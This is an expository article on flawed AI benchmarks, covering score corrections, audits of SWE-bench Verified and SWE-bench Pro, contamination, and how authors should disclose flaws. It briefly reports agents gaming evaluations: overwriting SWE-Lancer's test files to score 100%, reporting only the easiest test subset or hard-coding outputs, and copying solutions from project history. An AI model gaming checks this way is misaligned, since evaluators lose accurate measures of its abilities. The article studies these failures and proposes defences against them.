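Zhang and colleagues made a similar calculation for the ordering agent. If a gate flags 10% of conversations, catches between 18% and 22% of the bad ones and wrongly flags up to 5% of the good ones, the true share of bad conversations is between 29% and 56%. They warn that this is only an illustration, because they measured how many types of defect the gate caught rather than how many bad conversations, and did not measure wrong flags.

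In a more elaborate version, the analyst gives each error rate a probability distribution, draws thousands of combinations at random and reports the middle 95% of the corrected scores. Likely combinations then count for more than unlikely ones. The result can look like an ordinary confidence interval, but it depends heavily on the distributions the analyst chose, so a report should state and justify them.

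### Combining several flaws

The effects of two flaws can be added if the flaws change the verdicts on different runs. If one flaw causes 3 false passes in 100 runs and another causes 4 false fails among the other 97, the score is 1 percentage point too low. When both flaws affect the same run, adding their effects counts that run twice. On SWE-bench Lite, stronger tests and a repaired log reader exposed many of the same false passes, so adding the two counts gives 234, but the true total is 176.

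When a benchmark has two flaws, some errors disappear only after both are fixed. On ELT-Bench, the two repairs described earlier raised the number of passing tables by 15 and 4 when applied separately, but by 20 when applied together, so one table passed only after both changes. The safest method is to re-grade the same attempts after each repair alone and then after all of them together.

The order of corrections matters when one flaw acts before another. Suppose a model would solve 50% of tasks unaided, but leaked answers raise this to 60%. A grader with $a$ at 5% and $m$ at 10% then reports 56%. Correcting for the grader first gives 60%, and subtracting the 10 points for the leak then gives the true 50%. Subtracting the leak first and then correcting for the grader gives 48.2%. Margins of error from independent audits combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so margins of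 3 and 4 points give a combined margin of 5 points.

In August 2026, Caban proposed multiplying flaws instead. The proposal rates a benchmark from 0 to 1 on the validity of its tasks ($V_1$), its simulated users ($V_2$) and its grading ($V_3$), and then limits overall validity to

$$V_{\text{total}} \le V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3.$$

If the three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 42% is left. Caban presents this calculation as a rule of thumb that assumes the stages fail independently.

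Some quantities can be multiplied together. If 90% of tasks and 95% of graders are sound, and the two kinds of fault are independent, 85.5% of items have neither fault. When independent errors follow one another, the fractions of the gap between systems that each error leaves can also be multiplied. If noisy labels reduce every gap to 80% of its size and a noisy judge reduces the remaining gap to 85% of its size, a true lead of 10 points appears as 6.8.

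Multiplying ratings doesn't work for a benchmark score, because flaws can push the score in opposite directions. If leaked answers add 5 points and wrong answer keys remove 5, the score is right, but the two ratings of 0.95 multiply to 0.90. Caban's ratings also don't record the direction of each error. OSWorld gets a $V_1$ of 0.72 because broken tasks made scores on its Chrome section up to 28 points too low, and it would have got the same rating if those scores had been up to 28 points too high.

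The ratings also don't all measure the same thing. The figure for WebArena is based on points on a score, whereas the 0.59 for SWE-bench Verified is based on the share of agents that changed rank. The 41% share used is for SWE-bench Lite, and the share for Verified is 24%. For τ-bench, Caban combines user-simulation results from the retail tasks with the 38% that a do-nothing agent scores on the airline tasks. That agent scores only 6% on the retail tasks, and using this figure would raise $V_1$ from 0.62 to 0.94 and its product with $V_2$ from 0.55 to 0.83.

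Caban doesn't calculate a total for any real benchmark. The proposal defines $V_3$ as agreement between raters, but τ-bench, OSWorld and SWE-bench grade with a fixed rule, so there is no second rater. WebArena uses a language model to grade some tasks, but nobody has published how well it agrees with people. The product is a useful reminder that several moderate flaws can make a benchmark poor, but to correct a score, an evaluator still has to know which verdicts each flaw changed and in which direction.

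## How flawed benchmarks have been repaired or retired

SWE-bench has one of the longest public records of attempts to fix a benchmark. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI screened the benchmark's tasks, audited the ones it had kept, recommended a replacement and then withdrew that recommendation.

### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts from an issue, such as a user's bug report, that a developer later resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees, and the agent's code must pass all of them. The first set fails on the old code and passes on the developer's fix, so it checks whether the agent solved the problem. The second set passes on both, so it checks whether the agent broke anything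 else.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes three faults in SWE-bench tasks, all of which make scores too low. Some tests require details that the issue doesn't mention, some issues are too vague, and some test environments reject every solution. In one task, a user reports that a function in the scikit-learn library ignores its "copy" setting. The tests require the function to warn that the setting is obsolete, in the exact words the developers chose in a discussion the agent can't read, so an agent that only made the setting work would fail.

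OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either measure or reported another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. OpenAI published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the hard ones as possible and choosing the rest at random.

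GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Removing hard but fair tasks would also have raised the score, so OpenAI compared tasks that developers expected to take equally long. Scores rose within these groups too, which suggests that many of the discarded tasks had been unfair. Some were still solvable. If the 500 tasks in Verified are typical of those that survived the screening, GPT-4o must have solved about 8% of the discarded ones to average 16% overall. OpenAI acknowledges that removing a task after a single objection was probably too strict.

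The screening also focused much more on tests that were too strict than on tests that were too weak. Developers had to rate whether the tests rejected valid solutions, but could only use a general comment to report tests that accepted incorrect ones. This may help explain why Yu and colleagues later found 26 tasks in Verified with inadequate tests.

### Two reviews of Verified

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) reviewed the benchmark for the research group Epoch AI. They found 85 problems that none of the five leading agents had solved, checked 40 of them by hand and judged 14 invalid. At the same rate, the 85 would include about 30 invalid problems, or 6% of the benchmark. If the same rate also holds for problems that only one or two of the agents had solved, the estimate rises to 10%. Brand and Denain therefore put the share of invalid problems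 at 5% to 10%.

OpenAI's own audit found more. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They judged 82 of the problems (59.4%) to be flawed:

- In 49, the tests insisted on a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions.
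- In 26, the tests checked for behaviour outside the issue. One developer's fix had resolved three issues at once, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.
- The other 7 had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. It did not audit the other 362. If the engineers were right about the 82 problems they judged flawed, at least 16.4% of the full 500 are flawed. If 5% of the unaudited problems are also flawed, the total is about 20%.

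| Review | Items checked | Judged flawed | Share of the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, Verified | 40 of the 85 that five agents all failed | 14 | 5–10%, by extrapolation |
| OpenAI, Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | 82 | At least 16.4% |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | 286 that software had flagged | 200 or 249 | 27.4% or 34.1% |

OpenAI's figure for Verified is higher than Brand and Denain's partly because OpenAI started from a larger group of problems, including some that o3 solved part of the time, and partly because its reviewers found flaws in a larger share of the problems they checked. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the larger share, since Brand and Denain's rate was 35%, with a 95% interval from 22% to 50%. Brand and Denain are also unlikely to have defined flaws more narrowly, because they write that they were deliberately strict in order to find an upper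 limit. More probably, OpenAI's six reviewers per problem noticed faults that fewer reviewers would have missed.

### Errors in both directions

Models can pass at least some of the 82 flawed problems in Verified. The benchmark tracker Codesota lists a score of 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, or 438 of the 500 problems. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, or 418 problems, so Claude Opus 4.7 must have passed at least 20 of them.

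OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible, and memory is one likely reason. The tests for one of these problems need a new setting called `edit_only`, which is not explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a recollection that the web framework Django had added a setting with this name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, over as many as 15 turns, to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or issue texts. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5 could see the official fix and might have given away the answer, so a second model checked the strongest cases for hints. The results are good evidence that the models had seen the material, but they don't measure how much this raised the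 models' scores.

A pass that depends on a memorized name may be deserved. If GPT-5.2 worked out the repair and had memorized only the name Django's developers gave the setting, it solved the problem, and the memorized name prevented a false fail. An equally skilled model that hadn't memorized the name would fail. Contamination can therefore make one model's score more accurate but make the comparison between the two models worse. If GPT-5.2 had memorized the repair itself, its score is too high.

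Weak tests also raise scores. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches from three of the projects in Verified, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have accepted the agents' work at a rate about 24 points below the agents' test scores. That figure already allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they also rejected about a third of the human fixes that the projects had once accepted. They objected to some patches over style, which the benchmark doesn't claim to test. They objected to others for not fixing the issue or for breaking something else, and those patches are false passes.

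METR also looked for false fails by having maintainers review failed patches for 27 issues. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one. This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's 82 flawed problems, but METR covered only three of the 12 projects, and overly strict tests may be rarer in those three. A maintainer who refuses a working patch because of its style also wouldn't count it as a false fail. With only 27 issues, the true share of issues with false fails could be as high as 19%.

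Strict tests could thus lower a strong model's score on Verified by as much as 16 points. The 31 "almost impossible" problems could raise it by up to 6 points, and the stronger tests from Yu and colleagues lowered the score of the leading agent at the time by 1.4 points. These figures come from different agents, so adding them up wouldn't give the net error for any one agent. An evaluator would have to check one model's passes and fails for all three flaws to find even the direction of its net error.

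### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Scale Labs reported at Pro's launch that the best model scored 23.3%, while most leading models scored over 70% on Verified. OpenAI's memory test had also found fewer and milder cases of contamination on Pro than on Verified. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the center would also track Pro on its public dashboard, and noted that Pro's 731 public tasks cover four programming languages, while Verified covers only Python.

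The top score on those tasks reached 80.3% within eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of them, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two separate ways. AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times before a researcher made the final decision, and this review found 200 broken tasks. Five engineers also examined each task, and they found 249 broken. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of all the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

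The faults were familiar: overly strict tests, instructions that left out a requirement, tests that let incomplete work pass, and misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for one space while the hidden test expected two. These faults came from how Pro was built. Like SWE-bench, it turns past changes to real projects into tasks, and developers write the tests for a change to check their own solution, not every solution that would work.

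The best model passed some of Pro's broken tasks, so the flaws can't have lowered every model's score by 30 points. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%, but the best model had already scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. It must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agent-assisted review called broken, or at least 105 of the engineers' 249. Weak tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), account for some of these passes. Even if the model passed all 69, it also passed at least 36 tasks with a different main fault.

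It may have guessed the missing requirements, remembered them or looked them up. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June, because some models were copying the solution from the project's history. The engineers may also have mistaken some hard tasks for broken ones. But neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so OpenAI may have missed some broken tasks.

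### Repairing or deleting items

Repairing a benchmark's flawed items preserves more of it than other remedies do. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, built a tool that finds names, file paths and exact wordings that a test requires but the task description omits. In the SWE-Milestone benchmark, 25 of 98 graded tasks had a test that depended on an unstated name or path that an agent couldn't infer. Sections of code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar sections without one. Ding published the missing details so that evaluators can add them to the task descriptions.

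A repair that tells the model a function's name can make the task easier than a fair version would be, because the name may reveal how the original developer solved the problem. Repairs also make new scores incomparable with old ones until evaluators regrade the saved attempts or, if the instructions changed, rerun the old models.

Deleting flawed items takes less work than repairing them, and evaluators can recalculate old scores if they kept the result for each item. But deletion can favor one model if the auditor looks for flawed items only among that model's failures. Suppose two equally good models each score 80% on 500 problems. Both fail the same 60 problems, and each also fails 40 that the other passes. Half of the problems in each of these three groups are broken. If the auditor checks every problem that either model failed and deletes the 70 broken ones, each model scores 88.4%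 (380 of 430). If the auditor checks only the first model's failures, he deletes only 50 problems. The first model then scores 88.9% (400 of 450) and the second 84.4% (380 of 450), a gap of more than 4 points between equally good models, even though every deleted problem was broken.

Deleting tasks can also change what the benchmark measures. The developers estimated that 77.8% of the original SWE-bench tasks would take less than an hour, compared with over 90% of those in Verified. Brand and Denain point out that the screening favoured clearly written issues with well-defined solutions, which are not typical of a software engineer's work.

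Deleting problems from a benchmark is safest when the reason has nothing to do with whether models pass them. Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, reports leaving out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its computers. It estimates that without them, one model's score on a public leaderboard would have been 59.8% instead of 59.9%, and that no model's score could change by more than 3.2 percentage points. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 problems and OpenAI used 477, so their published scores came from slightly different tests.

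### How Harbor-Index chose its tasks

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe how they built a benchmark, Harbor-Index, by repairing some flawed tasks and dropping others. They started with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks and kept the 1,311 on which three leading models succeeded in at most a third of their attempts. An AI auditor cut these to 307, and human reviewers chose 100. Senior reviewers then read the agents' runs on those 100 tasks to look for false passes and false fails. They repaired the flawed tasks they could and dropped the others, which left 82 tasks.

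Human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken. Converting tasks to a common format caused some of the faults. On four tasks from the GAIA2 benchmark, the converted version never triggered the events the grader was waiting for, so every agent ran out of time.

The way tasks are selected still affects the scores. Shi and colleagues used three models to find hard tasks, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and later compared Gemini on Harbor-Index with models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and others that had played no part in the selection. This puts Gemini at a disadvantage, because the 82 tasks over-represent its weaknesses but not those peculiar to the other models. Shi and colleagues also dropped tasks that became too easy once repaired. This suits their aim of a test that leaves room for improvement, but it removes the tasks on which a repair would have raised scores the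 most.

The best agent scored 28.0%, or about 23 of the 82 tasks. Shi and colleagues chose the tasks for being hard, so the 72% failure rate doesn't apply to the original benchmarks. With so few tasks, the score has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is too wide to separate agents of similar ability.

### Second scores, new versions and retirement

Benchmark authors can continue the old series of scores after an audit by publishing two scores, one for the full set and one for the items that passed. Ganhotra (2026) recommends this in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* whenever part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest. The difference between the scores is also useful. Suppose two models both score 80% on Verified, but one passes 31 of the 82 flawed problems and the other passes 10. On the remaining 418 problems, the first scores 88.3% and the second 93.3%. The first model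 passed more of the problems that a fair solution often fails, which is a reason to check it for contamination. The cleaner score still has all the biases that come from deleting items, and it may include flawed items that the audit missed.

A second score, on the cleaner items alone, is possible only if the auditor says which items are flawed. OpenAI released the developers' ratings of all the tasks they screened in 2024. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI did not release its labels for individual tasks from either 2026 audit, so nobody else can calculate a score on the cleaner part of Verified or Pro.

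Authors can also release a new version. ProgramBench, from Meta, gives an agent a program that it can run but not read, and asks it to write another that behaves the same way. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* presents 50 new tasks of this type. AI judges examine each task for leaks, poor tests and ways to cheat, other AI agents repair it, and people make the final decision. The builders also remove duplicate tests, because one of the benchmark's measures is the share of tests passed, so a behaviour checked by five tests would count five times. The new tasks do not correct the original 200. If an agent scores differently on the two sets, the cause could be the better tests or the different programs.

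Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't reliably convert scores on an old version of a benchmark to scores on a new one. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives results for six models on the old and new versions of a coding benchmark. The new version has larger tasks and stricter standards. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell by 9.1 points, from 54.6% to 45.5%, while SWE-2's fell by 26.1 points, from 50.0% to 23.9%, moving it from third place to last. A trend line that joins the two versions is meaningful only if several models have scores on both. Changing only the scaffold can also make old and new scores incomparable. When Epoch AI upgraded its setup for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose so much that its default chart now shows only results from the new setup.

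The last resort is to retire the benchmark. This stops new misleading scores, but users can no longer compare new models with earlier ones, and the replacement may have the same faults, as SWE-bench Pro did. Evaluators can limit the loss by keeping the old results visible with a warning. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", and the testing company Vals AI lists its results for 88 models on a page marked as archived.

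### Audits by competitors

OpenAI had a commercial interest in both of its audits, because its models compete on the benchmarks. Such an auditor can favour its own products by choosing which items to check or when to publish, even if all its judgments are correct. The audit of Verified started from problems that o3, an OpenAI model, had failed, so deleting the 82 flawed problems would probably have favoured o3, as in the example of the two equal models. OpenAI didn't publish corrected scores, so it didn't gain in this way.

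OpenAI stood to gain from the end of Pro. The Decoder reports that in Artificial Analysis's coding index, OpenAI's agent Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, the agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. OpenAI's reversal also came just as a competitor launched a new model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the release of Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, on July 8.

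The timing is weak evidence of a motive. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks, 1,430 reviews in all, so the work must have begun well before that launch. Artificial Analysis had also dropped Pro weeks earlier, for a different reason. OpenAI's method included some protection against bias, since the engineers had to form a judgment from the instructions, tests and reference solution before they saw the software's analysis. But they reviewed only tasks that the software had flagged, which may have inclined them to find fault.

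Companies that build benchmarks also have interests. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes how Datacurve criticised Pro's graders while launching its own alternative, DeepSWE. An audit is more convincing when it draws on the failures and passes of several developers' models, and when outsiders can dispute each verdict. Outsiders have confirmed that Pro contains broken tasks. Reviewers for Harbor-Index found one whose tests require a log-message format that is missing from the instructions. But without OpenAI's labels, outsiders would have to repeat the whole audit to check whether 30% of the tasks are really broken.

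## What authors disclose and how to write a flaw statement

OpenAI's audits reported roughly how many tasks were broken, but not which ones. Most benchmark papers report neither the number of broken tasks nor which they are. Authors usually explain what they want a benchmark to measure, but seldom say how far off its scores could be.

### What the surveys found

The largest survey, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), covers 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts shared the reviewing and answered 21 questions about each paper. According to their answers, 78.2% of the papers defined the ability being measured, 53.4% gave some evidence that the benchmark measures it, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.

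These percentages are approximate because the experts often disagreed. Second reviewers coded 46 of the papers again, and the average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means two reviewers gave the same answer about 76% of the time.

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria. They found that most did not report statistical significance and most did not make their results easy to replicate. The criteria came from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers, according to Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024). Sixteen of the benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, test large general-purpose models, and eight test other kinds of AI. At least two members of the *BetterBench* team scored each benchmark and agreed on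 the result.

Zhu and colleagues chose their ten agent benchmarks from 17 that major AI companies had used or that had won awards. Their checklist has 43 items, 13 of them about reporting, and none of the ten benchmarks met all 13. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, came closest, omitting only a result for a trivial agent. It was also the only one to report statistical significance.

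*In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) surveys the literature on benchmark flaws and compares 13 proposed remedies with eight kinds of problem. No remedy solves all eight. For example, keeping the test set secret prevents contamination but doesn't correct wrong labels. The paper also applies a 12-item checklist to three well-known benchmarks, SuperGLUE, WinoGrande and ARC-AGI. None of them came with detailed information about its annotations, so outsiders can't see which labels the annotators disagreed on.

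All of these samples favour prominent benchmarks, and none includes benchmarks newer than early 2025. Bean and colleagues also note that their sample excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

### Four items about flaws

Four of Zhu and colleagues' reporting items concern flaws that authors know about or can't avoid. For each item, the table shows how many benchmarks met it, counted from the published item scores, and how Zhu and colleagues answered it in their example report for BIRD.

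| Item | What authors should provide | Benchmarks that met it | Model answer for BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| R.7 | The steps they took to prevent, find and correct flaws | 8 of 10 | A recheck of 500 tasks found that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong |
| R.8 | A discussion in words of how the remaining flaws could affect results | 6 of 10 | Wrong queries can distort scores and rankings |
| R.9 | A numerical analysis of that effect | 3 of 10 | A corrected score with a 95% interval |
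| R.11 | Guidance on how to interpret the results given the flaws | 2 of 10 | Use the interval instead of relying on the success rate alone |

Zhu and colleagues write that 80% of the benchmarks fail to acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. That figure matches R.11, which eight of the ten benchmarks failed, but not R.8, which six met. Cybench and MLE-bench passed R.11 because the assessors had found no significant flaws that needed explaining, so none of the ten earned the point by giving readers guidance.

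SWE-Lancer's developers knew that an agent might pass by manipulating the grader. They used end-to-end tests, which check a whole user workflow, to make this harder (R.7) and discussed its possible impact (R.8), but they did not measure the impact (R.9) or tell readers how to allow for it (R.11). Zhu and colleagues then showed that an agent could score 100% by overwriting the test files. The developers could have compared the test files before and after each run to count how many agents had changed them. Without that count, readers can't tell from the discussion how much, if at all, this trick inflated the published scores.

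A numerical analysis can also be too weak to help. KernelBench got credit for R.9, with a comment that its analysis was insufficient, and its tests overstated success by 31 points.

The answer to R.8 in the model report for BIRD mentions errors in scores and rankings but omits whether the scores are more likely to be too high or too low. The corrected score under R.9 implies that they are too high, but this depends on a doubtful assumption about which verdicts are wrong.

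### What a checklist score can and cannot show

Scoring papers against a checklist is an easy way to find out what authors leave out, and it lets researchers compare many benchmarks on the same terms. It is much less useful for checking whether a benchmark's scores are right.

SWE-bench Verified got full marks on all ten of Zhu and colleagues' items for task validity. It also got credit for verified tests, although the assessors commented that the paper mentions no verification. OpenAI later judged 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems to be flawed, mostly because of the tests. Bean and colleagues applied their own checklist to GSM8K and called it generally valid. They noted that contamination had probably raised scores, but did not mention that about 5% of the questions are invalid, which other researchers found by checking the questions.

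The total number of points is a poor measure of the size of the error, because every item counts the same. SWE-Lancer met eight of the ten task-validity items even though an agent could get a perfect score without doing any work. WebArena met only four, yet Zhu and colleagues estimate that its grading faults raise scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points.

Scores also depend on what the assessors read. SWE-bench Verified got no credit for trying to prevent or correct flaws, although OpenAI had paid 93 developers to screen its tasks. OpenAI described the screening on its website, but the assessors' comments cite sections of a paper, so the assessors may have missed it.

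Recorded runs can fill some of these gaps. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) identifies eleven checklist items as particularly suitable for checking this way and excludes eight others. Comparing end states, for example, often requires a database or another resource outside the transcript. An assessor covering the whole checklist therefore needs the paper, the code, the run records and a working copy of the benchmark.

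### Judging the direction of bias

Medical researchers have a standard way to record the likely direction of a bias. It is part of ROBINS-I, a tool that Jonathan Sterne and colleagues published in 2016 for judging how far to trust studies that compare treatments without assigning patients to them at random. Reviewers who combine such studies look at seven possible sources of bias, such as missing data, and rate how serious each one is.

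They can also record the likely direction of each bias. A bias may favour one of the treatments, move the result towards or away from "no difference", or have an unpredictable direction. For example, if healthier patients tended to choose a new drug, the comparison favours the drug.

Benchmark authors should say whether a flaw makes a score too high or too low. When scores are used to compare systems, authors should say whether the flaw favours some systems or shrinks the gaps between all of them, as happens when a grader's error rates are the same for every system.

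"Unpredictable" is the right description of a flaw's direction of bias when the flaw can push the score either way and nobody knows which effect is larger. It fairly described BIRD's wrong reference queries before anyone had checked which verdicts they affected, although the authors could still have given upper and lower bounds for the score.

"Direction unknown" is the wrong answer when a flaw can bias scores in only one direction. For example, a grader's habit of passing empty replies can't lower a model's score. The answer is also wrong when the direction depends on the model's ability in a known way. Authors who have measured the grader's error rates can state the true success rate below which scores are too high and above which they are too low.

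Authors who haven't checked which way a flaw biases results should write "not measured" rather than "unpredictable". ROBINS-I similarly has a separate rating, "no information", for studies that report too little for reviewers to judge the risk of bias.

### The parts of a flaw statement

A good flaw statement has seven parts:

- The mechanism, meaning how the flaw turns a correct attempt into a fail or an incorrect one into a pass.
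- The items affected, with their number and a list of identifiers, so that others can regrade or remove them.
- The direction of the bias and the reason for expecting it.
- The size of the bias in points on the score, with an interval, and not just the share of faulty items.
- How the authors checked, including how they chose the sample and whether they read both passes and fails.
- The systems that the flaw affects most.
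- The conclusions that readers should not draw.

The following example is invented. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 spreadsheet tasks, and agents A and B score 60% and 62%. A vague statement might read:

> Some tasks may contain errors, and automatic grading is imperfect. Readers should interpret the results with caution.

Nobody can act on this, because it would be equally true of almost any benchmark. An improved version, also invented, might read:

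> The grader compares answers as text, so it rejects a correct answer in a different format, such as 0.5 instead of 50%. This can happen on the 300 tasks whose answer is a percentage or a date (listed in the appendix). It makes scores too low, because it can only fail correct answers. Two reviewers, who had not seen the grader's verdicts, checked 100 random passes and 100 random fails from each agent. Of the fails, 15 of A's and 3 of B's were correct answers rejected for their format. The flaw lowers A's score by about 6 points (95% interval 3.7 to 9.3) and B's by about 1 point (0.4 to 3.2). A loses more because it usually writes percentages as decimals. The reviewers found no wrong answers among the passes, but up to about 3% of passes could still be wrong, which would make the scores up to 2 points too high. The scores do not show that B is better than A.

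The size of each correction comes from the sample. Agent A fails 40% of the tasks, and 15% of those failures should have been passes, which adds 6 points to its score. Agent B fails 38%, and 3% of those should have been passes, which adds 1.1 points. The corrected scores are 66.0% for A and 63.1% for B. A is now ahead, but the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points, so the data don't establish that A is better either.

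When authors can do only part of this, a statement that gives the flaw's mechanism, the direction of the bias and an upper limit on its size is still far more useful than a general warning. Such a statement would take only two sentences for the τ-bench airline tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

### Disclosure in recent benchmarks

Some benchmark authors now publish their own checklist results. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools on a person's behalf, reports scores for itself and five similar benchmarks on all 43 items in Zhu and colleagues' checklist. MultiVerse met 28 of the 33 items that applied, and the runner-up, GAIA2, met 26. A lead of two items is weak evidence of higher quality, particularly when the authors are scoring their own work.

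A separate check in the same paper is more informative. In 4,736 attempts, the conversation ended after one turn without a reply from the user. If agents had asked for missing information and received no answer, the benchmark would have been at fault. The authors had 100 of these attempts read twice, and none clearly contained such a request. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of the attempts, or roughly 140, could still contain one, which is few enough to rule out a large bias from this source.

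*BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking work, is less informative. It states that it satisfies all the relevant items and that its scores "only approximately quantify" how useful an agent would be. To support its grading, it reports that the automatic grader matched human grades more consistently than a second person did. But a grader can agree with people most of the time and still be too lenient when it disagrees, so readers also need to know whether the disagreements tend to raise or lower scores.

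*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, lists in an appendix faults that its authors and reviewers found in the scoring software. One fault cut the reward for the reference solution from 1.000 to 0.706. Another affected tasks that test whether an agent knows when to stop. If the agent repeated part of a method's name, the software recorded that it had stopped even though it had continued. This happened in 18 of 1,261 trials, so it changed the overall pass rate by at most 1.4 points. The fault helped agents that should have stopped and hurt agents that were right to continue, so the direction of the bias depends on the task. All the results in the paper come from the corrected software.

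### Publishing an audit trail

Ganhotra argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. It would explain how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, what the authors did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. Ganhotra's example is an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director doesn't know that the model may have been trained on some of the solutions, or that the benchmark's creators have abandoned it.

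AI companies already disclose some of these problems, but in footnotes without numbers. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 mentions evidence of memorisation next to the model's SWE-bench Pro score, and Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 mentions that its checks flagged "a subset of problems" in several coding benchmarks. Readers can infer that the scores may be too high, but not by how much.

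Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding test and its predecessor 68.5%, but did not describe the tasks or how it had vetted them. Companies have good reason to keep such tasks secret, because publishing them could contaminate later models. They could still publish the number of tasks, the grader's error rates and the results of an outside check.

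To see which systems a flaw favours, readers need records of each system's runs, not just an audit trail for the benchmark. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends that benchmark authors release complete records, with screenshots, tool results and timestamps, and report how often the grader rejects correct work. It also recommends giving the tasks, environment and grader a single version number, so that readers know which combination produced a score.

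### Objections to disclosure

Describing a flaw may help developers exploit it, and this is a real risk when the description amounts to instructions, as with the SWE-Lancer test files. But agents also find such weaknesses without help. In a pilot study for *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents tried to improve published scientific models using the original code and data. They gamed the evaluation on 5 of the 12 tasks, for instance by reporting results on only the easiest part of the test set or by writing the final outputs into the code. The researchers then kept the test data away from the agents and had a separate agent do the scoring. Automated auditors found no gaming in the main experiment. The same kind of auditor had caught every known case from the pilot, so the result is fairly convincing. It suggests that repairing a weakness protects a benchmark better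 than hiding it.

Authors can also limit what they reveal. Security researchers often report a vulnerability privately and publish the details once it is fixed, and benchmark authors can do the same with a working exploit. In the meantime, they can publish the direction and size of the bias. They can encrypt the list of affected items so that web crawlers don't collect it, although Gevers and colleagues warn that examples printed in papers still end up in training data. There is also a case for leaving a few wrong answer keys off the public list, because a model that reproduces them has probably memorised the test. Authors who do this should say how many they held back.

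The second objection is cost. At the rates used earlier for MMLU, 15 minutes per check and $100 an hour, the 400 checks in the invented example would take 100 hours and cost $10,000. Checking long agent runs could cost several times as much. That is a lot for a small research group, but the most useful first steps take little human time. These are running a trivial agent and a known correct solution, and explaining which way a known flaw biases results. It is reasonable to expect the full set of checks from companies that use a benchmark to support decisions about releasing a model. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent "safety cases", the arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy.

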